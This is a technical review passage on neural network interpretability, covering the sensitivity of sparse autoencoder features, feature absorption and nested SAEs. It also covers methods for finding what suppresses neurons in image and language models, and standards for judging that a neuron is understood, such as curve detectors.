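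They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 were suitable for the test, and most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (1.7%) fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature has few silent matches.

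Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that would fire on 80% of such texts in the long run has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would score that low by chance, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23 that fired on two texts or fewer, because the same feature would have less than one chance in 10,000 of scoring that low.

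The new texts seem to have been fair. In the blinded check described in the first section, raters found the failed texts nearly as convincing as a feature's real examples. They also rated all 16 decoys, which GPT-4.1-mini had written for other features, as unrelated or only weakly related. At least one of the researchers was among the raters, but the blinding should have limited any bias. Copying was not a problem either, because a new text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example slightly less often than two real examples shared one with each other.

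The larger doubt is about the excluded features. To qualify, a feature had to provide 15 examples within 2 million tokens of text and keep firing on at least 90% of them after they were cut down to excerpts. The second rule is sensible, since a feature that needs a long passage would otherwise fail on short texts for a trivial reason. But together the rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in SAEs with about 65,000 features. The 6% therefore describes fairly common features that depend on a few nearby words, and the rate could be higher or lower among the rest.

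The 6% also leaves out mismatches between a feature and its name. If a feature named "harmful requests" has only fired on questions about drugs, the new texts will also be questions about drugs. The feature may then score 1.00, even though it would miss requests for help with fraud. Tian and colleagues describe their measure as the result a perfect explanation would give, one precise enough to produce convincing examples but no broader. Real explanations are often broader, so users can expect a feature to stay silent on more inputs that match its explanation than this test finds.

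Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs of different sizes, taking 2,500 features from each before filtering. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so features in the larger SAEs were silent on roughly twice the share of new texts. The comparison is imperfect because the filter kept only about a fifth of the features in the largest SAEs and half in the smaller ones. Still, the trend held when they accounted for how often features fire, and appeared in all seven designs of smaller SAEs that they tested on two models. At a given size, features were more sensitive in SAEs that allowed more of them to be active at once.

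### How a specific feature absorbs part of a general one

A known cause of gaps, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, would produce both of these patterns. It follows from how researchers train SAEs.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short", the model's activations are s + t. In the simplest kind of SAE, each feature's decoder direction also has length 1, and the training penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The SAE can rebuild s + t in two ways:

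two features: 1 · s + 1 · t, with a sum of 1 + 1 = 2

one feature: √2 · (s + t)/√2, with a sum of √2 ≈ 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. The feature for "short" ends up with a decoder direction that includes part of "starts with S". The general feature no longer has to fire on "short", and firing would make the reconstruction inexact. To stay silent there and still fire on other S-words, it needs a negative encoder weight on t. This inhibition is in the SAE's encoder, and the model's own neurons need not contain anything like it. Training also favors the second reconstruction in SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalizing the sum of their activations, because it uses one feature instead of two.

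An SAE can use one combined feature in place of two only because "short" always starts with S. If it sometimes didn't, the combined feature would add a "starts with S" component that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features, one present in 25% of inputs and three each present in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE's feature for the common one was silent whenever the rarer one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a setup of this kind.

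The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE feature for S-words was a good detector overall, with an F1 score of 0.81. The decoder direction of the "short" feature pointed toward "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as that of the S-word feature, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed its "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the "short" feature was supplying the letter S.

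Absorption makes the general feature hard to describe. "Words beginning with S" accurately describes what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations, but not when it fires. Adding "except 'short'" fixes this, but the exception is a by-product of training the SAE. Researchers can usually fix an overly broad description with a narrower phrase, but the exceptions caused by absorption may have nothing in common except that each has its own feature.

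Features can also divide inputs more neatly. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. If someone described either feature as "words beginning with L", many words that fit the description would not activate it. Adding "lowercase" or "capital" to the description would exclude most of those words.

Small gaps are easy to overlook. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of an S-feature that fires on 95% of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5%. If each of ten new texts contained one random S-word, the feature would have about a 60% chance of firing on all ten.

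### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues needed to know when the model had the first letter available. They trained a probe for each letter. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in the model's activations, and researchers train it on labeled examples. They then looked for words on which the probe found the right letter but the main SAE feature for that letter, or every one of them if there were several, was silent. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

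absorbed words / words whose first letter the probe identified.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Rates were higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at a time, which matches how sensitivity varied in the tests by Tian and colleagues. When an SAE has more features, more individual words get their own, and a tighter limit on active features makes it more useful to leave one off. The match doesn't prove that absorption caused the fall in sensitivity, since nobody checked which other features fired on the texts where the expected feature stayed silent.

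Chanin and colleagues think their rates are too low because they did not count a word if several features shared the missing information or if the main feature still fired weakly. *SAEBench* added ways to detect both cases. It also changed how the test identifies the feature responsible. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the original version removed features and observed the effect on the model's answer, while the newer one measures each feature's contribution to the probe. Rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

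### Nested dictionaries

The most successful remedy so far is to train the SAE with its features in nested groups, each of which has to rebuild the activations as well as it can on its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* with an SAE of 65,536 features. The smallest group was the first 2,048 features, the next was the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Suppose the feature for S-words is in the first group and the one for "short" is only in a later one. The first group can't rely on the "short" feature to supply the S, so the S-words feature has to fire on "short" too.

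They compared it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, using the tests in *SAEBench*. Both averaged 40 active features per token.

| | Ordinary SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the model's activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested SAE rebuilt the activations slightly less well and took about 50% longer to train, but it reduced absorption by about 90%. For example, in a smaller model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature SAE had one feature that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature was silent on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A 25,000-feature nested SAE also had a "Lily" feature, but its general feature for female names still fired on that name.

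Bussmann and colleagues also had a language model explain 1,000 features from each type of SAE and use the explanations to predict when the features would fire. The nested SAE and the ordinary one scored about the same. This may be because absorption affected few of those features, but the result also fits the earlier evidence that such scores can miss even large differences in sensitivity.

Nesting only removes the incentive when the general and the specific feature are in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048, one feature can still fire in place of both. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell with size in nested SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise credits nesting with a substantial reduction in absorption but does not describe the problems of SAEs as fully resolved. The absorption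 rates in the table are only for features that detect a word's first letter, which researchers chose because the right answer is easy to check. No comparable rate exists for a concept such as harmful requests, where a gap would matter more.

### SAE features as detectors

A feature that reliably fired on every instance of its concept would make a good detector, and researchers could compare it with a plain probe. No SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested detected first letters as well as the probe did. First-letter features tended to have a high explained share and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many, so changing the number of active features reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

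Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked up to 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding this method to five standard ones would help a researcher who uses whichever method does best on a validation set for each task. The SAE method was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance on new data.

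Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when labeled examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They found no meaningful improvement in either case, or when some labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse than a plain probe. Classifiers that used more features did better, as we would expect if features partly fill each other's gaps. But even 128 features did not outperform the standard methods.

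The comparison favors probes, which are given labels, while an SAE has to learn its features without being told which concepts matter. It also leaves open whether these tasks correspond to concepts that the model represents simply. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this doubt by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Every feature was a direction, as SAEs assume, and many could occur only when a more general feature was present. Each SAE had 4,096 features, and the researchers compared when each of these fired with when the true feature it matched best was present. Nested SAEs matched the true features best, but no design was perfect, and SAE features were again weak detectors. Because SAEs are meant for these conditions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails here has little hope on a real language model.

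Probes can also help explain why an SAE feature is silent on an input it seems to cover. If a probe finds the concept there, the information was present in the model's activations, and the researcher should look for another feature that carries it. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept on that input, which would explain the silence. But a probe needs labeled examples, which are hard to get for vague concepts, and it can pick up information that the model never uses. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues removed features and checked how the model's answer changed. They could do so only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by that point attention had already copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

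## Finding and testing what suppresses a neuron

If a probe detects a date in a model's activations but the "dates" neuron is silent, something else in the input may be suppressing the neuron. A researcher can test this by editing the input and rerunning the network.

### From a silent match to a tested cause

The researcher first collects silent matches, which are inputs that fit the explanation but don't make the neuron fire. The quickest way to find them is to write inputs to match the explanation. The researcher then pairs each silent match with a nearly identical input that makes the neuron fire. The closer the two inputs are, the fewer differences could explain the silence. If several differences remain, the researcher can change them one at a time until the neuron starts or stops firing.

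Suppose the "dates" neuron is silent on "notes/03-05" and fires on "notes March 5". Perhaps it needs the month as a word, or perhaps the slash suppresses it. Two more inputs separate these explanations:

| Input | If the month must be a word | If a slash suppresses the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| notes March 5 | Fires | Fires |
| notes/March 5 | Fires | Silent |
| notes 03-05 | Silent | Fires |
| notes/03-05 | Silent | Silent |

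The second row adds the slash to an input that made the neuron fire, and the third removes it from an input that didn't. If the neuron is silent on both inputs, both explanations may be true.

Adding and removing a suspected suppressor are both worth doing, because either test alone can mislead. Removing one of two suppressors may have no visible effect, as with the quoted date that also had a slash, but adding either one to a plain date will still silence the neuron. Adding can mislead because extra text can draw attention away from the date, and anything pasted into a picture covers part of it. The researcher should therefore also add something harmless of the same size and see whether that silences the neuron too.

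The last step is to predict the neuron's behavior on new inputs. For example, the researcher might write 50 new dates with a slash and 50 without. If the neuron is silent on 45 of the dates with a slash and 5 of those without, the slash explains most of the silence. If it is silent on only 25 of the dates with a slash, "slash" may be too broad a description of the suppressor, just as "web development" was too broad for the Dart feature. Perhaps only a slash directly before the date suppresses the neuron.

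### What it means to encode an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested suppression by adding things to pictures, using more than 3,000 units in three image networks. They say that neuron j encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if

f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0]).

Here f_j is the neuron's activation, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Everything else in the input stays the same.

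A concept can meet this condition by lowering an activation from 5 to 4, even though the neuron still fires. A negative account has to explain silent matches, so it needs a concept that brings the activation down to the threshold. The definition covers only one context at a time, so a concept may suppress a neuron in one picture but not in another. A "concept" here can be any family of patterns with the same effect on the neuron, even if nobody can put it into words.

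Hesse and colleagues show how a network can implement a neuron that fires when a concept is absent. The neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of excitation when the concept is absent, which can be another concept or a positive bias. If the bias is large enough, the neuron fires on every input that doesn't contain the concept, so the inputs that activate it most may have nothing in common except that the concept is missing.

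In practice, adding a concept to a photograph or removing one also changes something else in the image. Removing a dog, for example, means putting something else where the dog was. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only approximate the definition.

### Searching inputs that contain the suppressor

The inputs researchers usually examine are a poor place to look for suppressors. For example, the snout of a Sussex spaniel might lower a network's output for "Irish setter", but few photographs of Irish setters contain a spaniel's snout. An attribution map highlights the parts of a picture that raised or lowered an output, so it can't reveal a suppressor that isn't in the picture.

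Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for the setter output on pictures of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. Regions with negative attributions are candidate suppressors. Their other method, minimization, looks for the input that gives the neuron its lowest pre-activation:

x̂ = argminₓ z_j(x).

In their experiments with photographs, they searched real images for the small patches with the lowest values.

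They first tried both methods on two tiny networks. One imitates a motion detector in the fruit fly's visual system. It subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it fires when something moves right, unless something also moves left. Standard attribution and the most activating patch revealed only the rightward motion, while the new methods also revealed the leftward motion that suppresses the detector.

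They trained the other network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Red and blue pixels excited its "no green pixel" output, and green ones inhibited it. The standard methods highlighted the red and blue pixels, which can't distinguish images with a green pixel from those without one because they appear in both. Both new methods highlighted the green pixel.

But negative attributions can be noise, and calculating them for every class on every image takes a lot of compute. Hesse and colleagues suggest first using minimization to choose which images to examine. For each ResNet-50 channel they studied, they computed attributions on the ten images that contained its least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 on random images. The random images may contain suppressors too, but an average as high as 112 also suggests a good deal of noise.

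### Pasting patches into pictures

In their main experiment, Hesse and colleagues tested units from the last layer before the classifier in three networks. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, whose units are called channels and produce a value at every position in the picture. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the picture into tokens. For each unit, they found the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the mean activation over all units.

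| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the mean activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68, so covering a corner explains little of the drop. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. In ViT-B/16, the gap between the two kinds of patch was smaller. Its figures are negative because they use the lowest value among the picture's tokens.

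The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Earlier in ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first of its four blocks but weaker in the middle two.

This is good evidence that nearly every channel has patterns that push it down, but it is weaker evidence about silence. In the two convolutional networks, each activation is an average over all positions in the picture, and the values can be negative. A patch chosen for its low activation can therefore lower the average through the values in its own corner, even if the channel responds to the dog in the middle as before. In VGG19, patches 32, 48 and 64 pixels wide lowered the mean by 0.84, 2.04 and 3.36, almost in proportion to their area, which fits this explanation. Similarly, the lowest token in ViT-B/16 may be one that covers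 the patch. Comparing the activation at each position before and after the insertion would show whether the patch suppresses the channel's response to the rest of the picture.

Hesse and colleagues also tested whether these patches change the network's answers. For every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also change the answer by adding evidence for that animal. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore affects the answers, but for far fewer than 84% of images.

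### Why "NOT" in an explanation doesn't mean suppression

Some explanations already seem to name what a neuron doesn't respond to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with formulas such as "water AND NOT blue". They compared where a formula fits an image with where the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. The search starts with single concepts and combines the best ones into longer formulas, looking for the highest intersection over union (IoU) between the two regions (*CoSy*, 2024). Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with formulas of ten concepts, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

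A formula containing "NOT blue" only describes where the neuron fires, so it doesn't show that blue suppresses the neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes "AND NOT" as an operation that removes the elements two concepts share.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60 pictures of lakes and is silent on 40 pictures of swimming pools. "Water" fits all 100 pictures, so its IoU with the neuron's firing is 0.60. "Water AND NOT swimming pool" has an IoU of 1. But the neuron may be silent on pools only because they lack the reeds and muddy banks that excite it. In that case, adding a pool to a picture of a lake would not silence the neuron.

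The search can also miss a real suppressor. If none of the setter pictures contains a spaniel, "setter AND NOT spaniel" matches the same pictures as "setter", so adding "NOT spaniel" doesn't raise the IoU, even if a spaniel would strongly suppress the neuron.

Hesse and colleagues tested these formulas by pasting in patches that showed the concept after "NOT". In VGG19, the mean activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The concepts after "NOT" therefore did not suppress the channels measurably more than random patches did. The figures for random patches differ from those in the table because this test included only channels whose formula contained a "NOT". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) had already criticized the lack of validation for these formulas.

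### Do the least activating images mean anything in late layers?

Hesse and colleagues worked mainly with late layers, where Hamblin and colleagues had argued in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* that the least activating images are plausibly uninformative. Hamblin and colleagues found that in the first layer of the image network InceptionV1, a feature's least activating images resembled its most activating ones with the colors reversed, for example with black above orange instead of orange above black. In a late layer, the two sets seemed unrelated. In their experiment, people saw a feature's most activating images and tried to pick out one of its least activating images. People could learn to do this for the first layer but not for later ones.

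The patch experiment is consistent with this, because a picture can lower a channel's activation even if no one can explain why. The disagreement is over whether people can make sense of suppressors in late layers. Hesse and colleagues give three examples where they can. One ResNet-50 channel responds to Border Collies, and its least activating patches show Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues report that channels important for one class often encode the absence of concepts from closely related classes, which would help the network tell similar animals apart.

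For each channel, they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to show a single concept, so the examples look more uniform than the channels are. They acknowledge that the full sets for two of the channels contain several concepts.

The human experiment is not decisive either. It shows that people can't predict the least activating images from the most activating ones in later layers, but the least activating images could still have a pattern of their own. Someone who had seen only Border Collies, for example, would have little reason to guess that the least activating images show Leonbergers, because a Leonberger is not the opposite of a Border Collie. A better test would show people all eight patches from randomly chosen channels, mixed with sets of random patches, and ask which sets have something in common.

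Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to look for possible suppressors in the least activating patches, then test each one on inputs that excite the neuron. Hamblin and colleagues report that in deeper layers, the images with the most excitation and inhibition tend to be the same for many different features, which they attribute to superposition. A researcher should therefore also check whether a proposed suppressor lowers the neuron's activation more than that of its neighbors.

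### A network that relied on a missing patch

A suppressor can also cause a bias. In a public collection of skin photographs, images of benign lesions often contain colorful patches, and a network trained on them may learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. To study this bias, Hesse and colleagues added an artificial patch to every benign training image but to no malignant ones.

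They trained three networks, the first without correction. For the second, they used an existing method that penalizes the network during training when the patch affects its "benign" output. For the third, they also penalized the patch's effect on the "malignant" output. The table gives the share of test images each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Correction | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
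|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| "Benign" output only | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Both outputs | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

On images without patches, the second network had an average accuracy of 0.77, close to the 0.81 of a network trained without patches. But adding a patch to the malignant images cut accuracy on them from 0.88 to 0.17, so testing only on images without patches could have missed the remaining bias. The network now relied less on the patch as evidence for "benign", but the patch still suppressed the "malignant" output. Attribution maps for that output also showed the patch as inhibitory.

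The third network had an average accuracy of 0.81 on images without patches, as good as that of the network trained without patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. That conclusion seems too strong, because adding a patch still cut the third network's accuracy on malignant images from 0.88 to 0.43. The correction also helped when they weakened the bias in the training data and when they used a vision transformer, although the gain over the existing method was smaller for the transformer.

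### Descriptions of suppressors in the visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, wrote separate descriptions of what activates and what suppresses neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They studied V1, the first visual area, and V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes and textures. They used "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to pictures.

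The researchers used the twin to find which 15 of 1.2 million images activated each neuron most and which 15 activated it least. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned each of these images in detail and then summarized what each set had in common. An image generator drew new pictures from these descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The researchers also tried rotating, resizing and moving each picture. They counted a description as successful if the neuron's response to the best picture was in the top or bottom 5% of its responses to natural images. For comparison, they made the same adjustments to random images.

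| Area and description | Neurons tested | Success | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activating | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

In V4, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked as well as descriptions of what activates it, but in V1 the suppressor descriptions failed for about 43% of neurons. They seem to have worked either very well or hardly at all in V1, because 47.8% of neurons reached the bottom 1% of responses and only 59.5% reached the bottom 10%.

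Lad and colleagues suggest that many different things may suppress a V1 neuron, so that one description covers only some of them. They also suggest that language and image generators may be too imprecise for details such as the exact angle of an edge. This imprecision can't easily account for the whole gap, because descriptions of what activates V1 neurons depend on similar details and succeeded 96.1% of the time.

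A neuron needed only one good picture to pass, so the test is more lenient than a measurement of sensitivity. The pictures also showed the suppressor without necessarily including anything that excites the neuron, so they show what produces a low response but not what would cancel a high one. The twins learned from recordings of real neurons, but the researchers did not show the new pictures to the monkeys.

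They tested suppression only in neurons with enough baseline activity to show a decrease. Many artificial neurons and nearly all SAE features are silent on most inputs, so would not have qualified. To use this method on them, a researcher would have to rank images by pre-activation, or add the suspected suppressor to inputs that already make the unit fire.

### Automated tests of a hypothesis

Lad and colleagues left most of this work, apart from the final scoring, to existing models. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to check explanations of neurons in image networks. Its system, SIEVE, selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to most others. It groups each neuron's top 20 images by similarity and proposes up to two concepts for each group. An image generator then draws pictures of each concept, and SIEVE measures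 the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so only the second concept passed the test. The activation rate, a form of sensitivity with a high threshold, revealed an error that the top images could not.

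In ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. This comparison favors SIEVE because SIEVE discards concepts with low activation rates before computing the mean. Without the verification step, its mean was 73%, still higher than CLIP-Dissect's. SIEVE also depends on how well the generator can draw the relevant kind of image. On a network trained on satellite images, its mean activation rate fell to 75%.

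Ji and colleagues test only what activates a neuron. When a concept has an activation rate of 0.26, the neuron fails to reach the threshold on 74% of the pictures, and SIEVE drops the concept. Usually the concept is wrong. But if the neuron responds to beards except when the picture also shows a hat, SIEVE would discard a correct account of what activates the neuron because it omits what suppresses it. To detect this, the system would have to generate the same bearded face with and without a hat.

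An agent, meaning a language model that can run its own experiments, could do this. MAIA and SAGE, described earlier, already run repeated tests, and other projects have used language models to look for counterexamples.

A counterexample alone doesn't show what caused the silence, so an agent would need to follow each one with a paired edit. It would also need to save some inputs for a final test. An agent that tries hundreds of edits will probably find a few that silence the neuron for unrelated reasons, and it could easily mistake one for a general suppressor.

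### What researchers have shown in language models

Text is easier to edit than a photograph, because a researcher can change one word without covering up the rest of the sentence. The case of Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan in Claude 3.5 Haiku includes most of the steps described above: a pair of similar prompts, a proposed suppressor, and tests that added and removed it. Lindsey and colleagues added and removed the suppressing features inside the model, so they tested them directly instead of relying on a particular word to activate them.

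That is strong evidence for one mechanism, but it doesn't show how common suppression is across a language model's neurons. Hesse and colleagues took their counts from image networks. They leave language models to future work and suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts make a model less likely to predict a particular word. A researcher could start with a word such as "Paris", compute attributions for it on prompts where the model predicts something else, and look for the words in those prompts that make "Paris" less likely.

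Paired tests would also work well on the neurons described earlier. Gibson's analysis of weights implies that American spellings lower the pre-activation of the Commonwealth English neuron in GPT-2 Small. To test this, someone could take a British text on which the neuron fires and replace "favour" with "favor". They should also try replacing "favour" with a neutral word, to separate the effect of adding an American word from that of losing a British one. If the neuron fires with the neutral word but not with "favor", the American spelling is suppressing it.

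## How researchers decide that a neuron is understood

Suppose a researcher's edits show that a slash silences the "dates" neuron. Other things may silence it too, so the researcher has to decide whether the account is good enough. The field has at least five standards for this, and some are far stricter than others about inputs on which the neuron does not fire.

### Five standards for understanding a neuron

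| Standard | The neuron counts as understood when | What this asks about silence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible label | A phrase fits its strongest examples | Nothing |
| Prediction | The phrase predicts its activations on new inputs | Correct predictions on whatever silent inputs the sample contains |
| Causal effect | Changing its activation changes the network's output as expected | Nothing, unless someone switches the neuron on where it was silent |
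| Mechanism | The weights show what raises and lowers its pre-activation | A source for the inhibition |
| Replacement | A hand-built neuron responds as it does | Silence on the same test inputs |

A label can seem plausible and earn a good prediction score even when the neuron stays silent on many inputs that match it, as the audit of GPT-4's explanations showed. Causal tests instead check whether a neuron that responds selectively to a concept affects what the network does. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed the units that linear probes had identified as highly selective, and the network's performance fell only slightly. Similarly, *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that "number detectors", units that seem to respond to how many objects a picture shows, are not critical to how the network as a whole represents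 number.

Setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing, so a researcher who wants to know how its silence affects the network has to switch the neuron on where it was silent. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the "unknown name" features in the Michael Jordan prompt.

Would it help to combine several standards? Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, did this for ten neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The combined score averages selectivity, causal impact, robustness to distortions of the image and agreement with human raters. Selectivity is

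S = Φ(J · d / √2),

where d is the neuron's average activation on images of the concept minus its average on other images, divided by the pooled standard deviation. J is a correction for small samples, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. All ten neurons scored about 1.00.

A neuron can get nearly that score while failing to fire on half of the images that show its concept. Suppose an invented neuron is tested on 300 images, 30 of which show the concept. It outputs 10 on 15 of those 30 and 0 on everything else, so its sensitivity is 0.50. The pooled standard deviation is 1.59, d is 3.15, and S is 0.99. S stays high despite the 15 misses because the output never varies on the other 270 images, which keeps the pooled standard deviation small.

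The other parts of the score don't make up for this. To measure causal impact, Bocini multiplied each neuron's activation by 0 and by 2 and recorded how much the network's output changed. A silent neuron stays at 0 either way, so silent matches lower the average, but a neuron that always fires and has little influence gets the same low score. The human part counts a natural image of the concept only if it activates the neuron above the 95th percentile of that neuron's activations on other images, which leaves out every silent match.

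### Ten neurons that detect curves

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are probably among the most closely studied neurons in any artificial network. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week studying ten of them but spent months. Each responds most strongly to curves in a different orientation.

They noticed that people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may have different claims in mind, and they defended four:

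- **Causality:** the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- **Generality:** it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their color, brightness or texture, and across a wide range of radii.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** the neurons together cover all orientations.

The claim that a neuron is general is a claim about its sensitivity. The claim that the neurons form a family, with each responding to curves in a different orientation, helps explain silence, because a curve in the wrong orientation for one neuron should make another fire. The family doesn't cover every orientation, and the researchers attribute the gaps partly to other neurons in the network that respond to two orientations at once.

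For one neuron, number 379 in its layer, they recorded pre-activations across the dataset. The average was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. They then looked at random images from every level:

| Pre-activation | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves in the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly rotated |
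| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The last two rows begin to account for what keeps the neuron from firing. Straight lines leave it silent because they give it little net excitation, while a curve that bends the wrong way pushes it far below the threshold. To test whether an opposing curve can also cancel the response to a curve that excites the neuron, researchers would need a picture with both, like the crossed arcs described earlier.

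Cammarata also labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The labels agreed well with the activations, and some of the neuron's apparent errors were actually labeling mistakes. Attribution showed that several images labeled as having no curve contained a faint one that had made the neuron fire.

Sensitivity was much harder to measure. After weighting the images by how often each level of activation occurs, the researchers found that the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labeled as curves. They attributed this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve.

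They were cautious because even a low rate of labeling errors can make a perfect detector look insensitive. Suppose a million image crops include 1,000 curves, and the neuron fires strongly on exactly those. If the labeler finds all 1,000 but also mistakes 1% of the other 999,000 crops for curves, the neuron will be silent on 9,990 crops labeled as curves. Its measured sensitivity will be 1,000/10,990, or about 9%. So even months of work did not produce a reliable measurement of sensitivity on photographs.

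Cammarata and colleagues asked whether it is important to consider the many cases in which a neuron doesn't fire. They instead multiplied each activation by how often it occurs, to estimate how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. This is a sensible way to estimate what the neuron passes on to the next layer. But it can't support a claim that the neuron detects curves in general, because an input on which the neuron is silent contributes zero, whether it shows a perfect curve or a blank wall.

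Drawing the curves by computer avoids labeling errors, since the researcher knows each curve's radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. The description "curves in this orientation" does not explain this sensitivity, and the researchers describe the neurons as fragile.

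### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), many of the same researchers worked out from InceptionV1's weights how the network detects curves. They then built a small network on the same principles, setting its weights by hand instead of training them. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its curve neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did.

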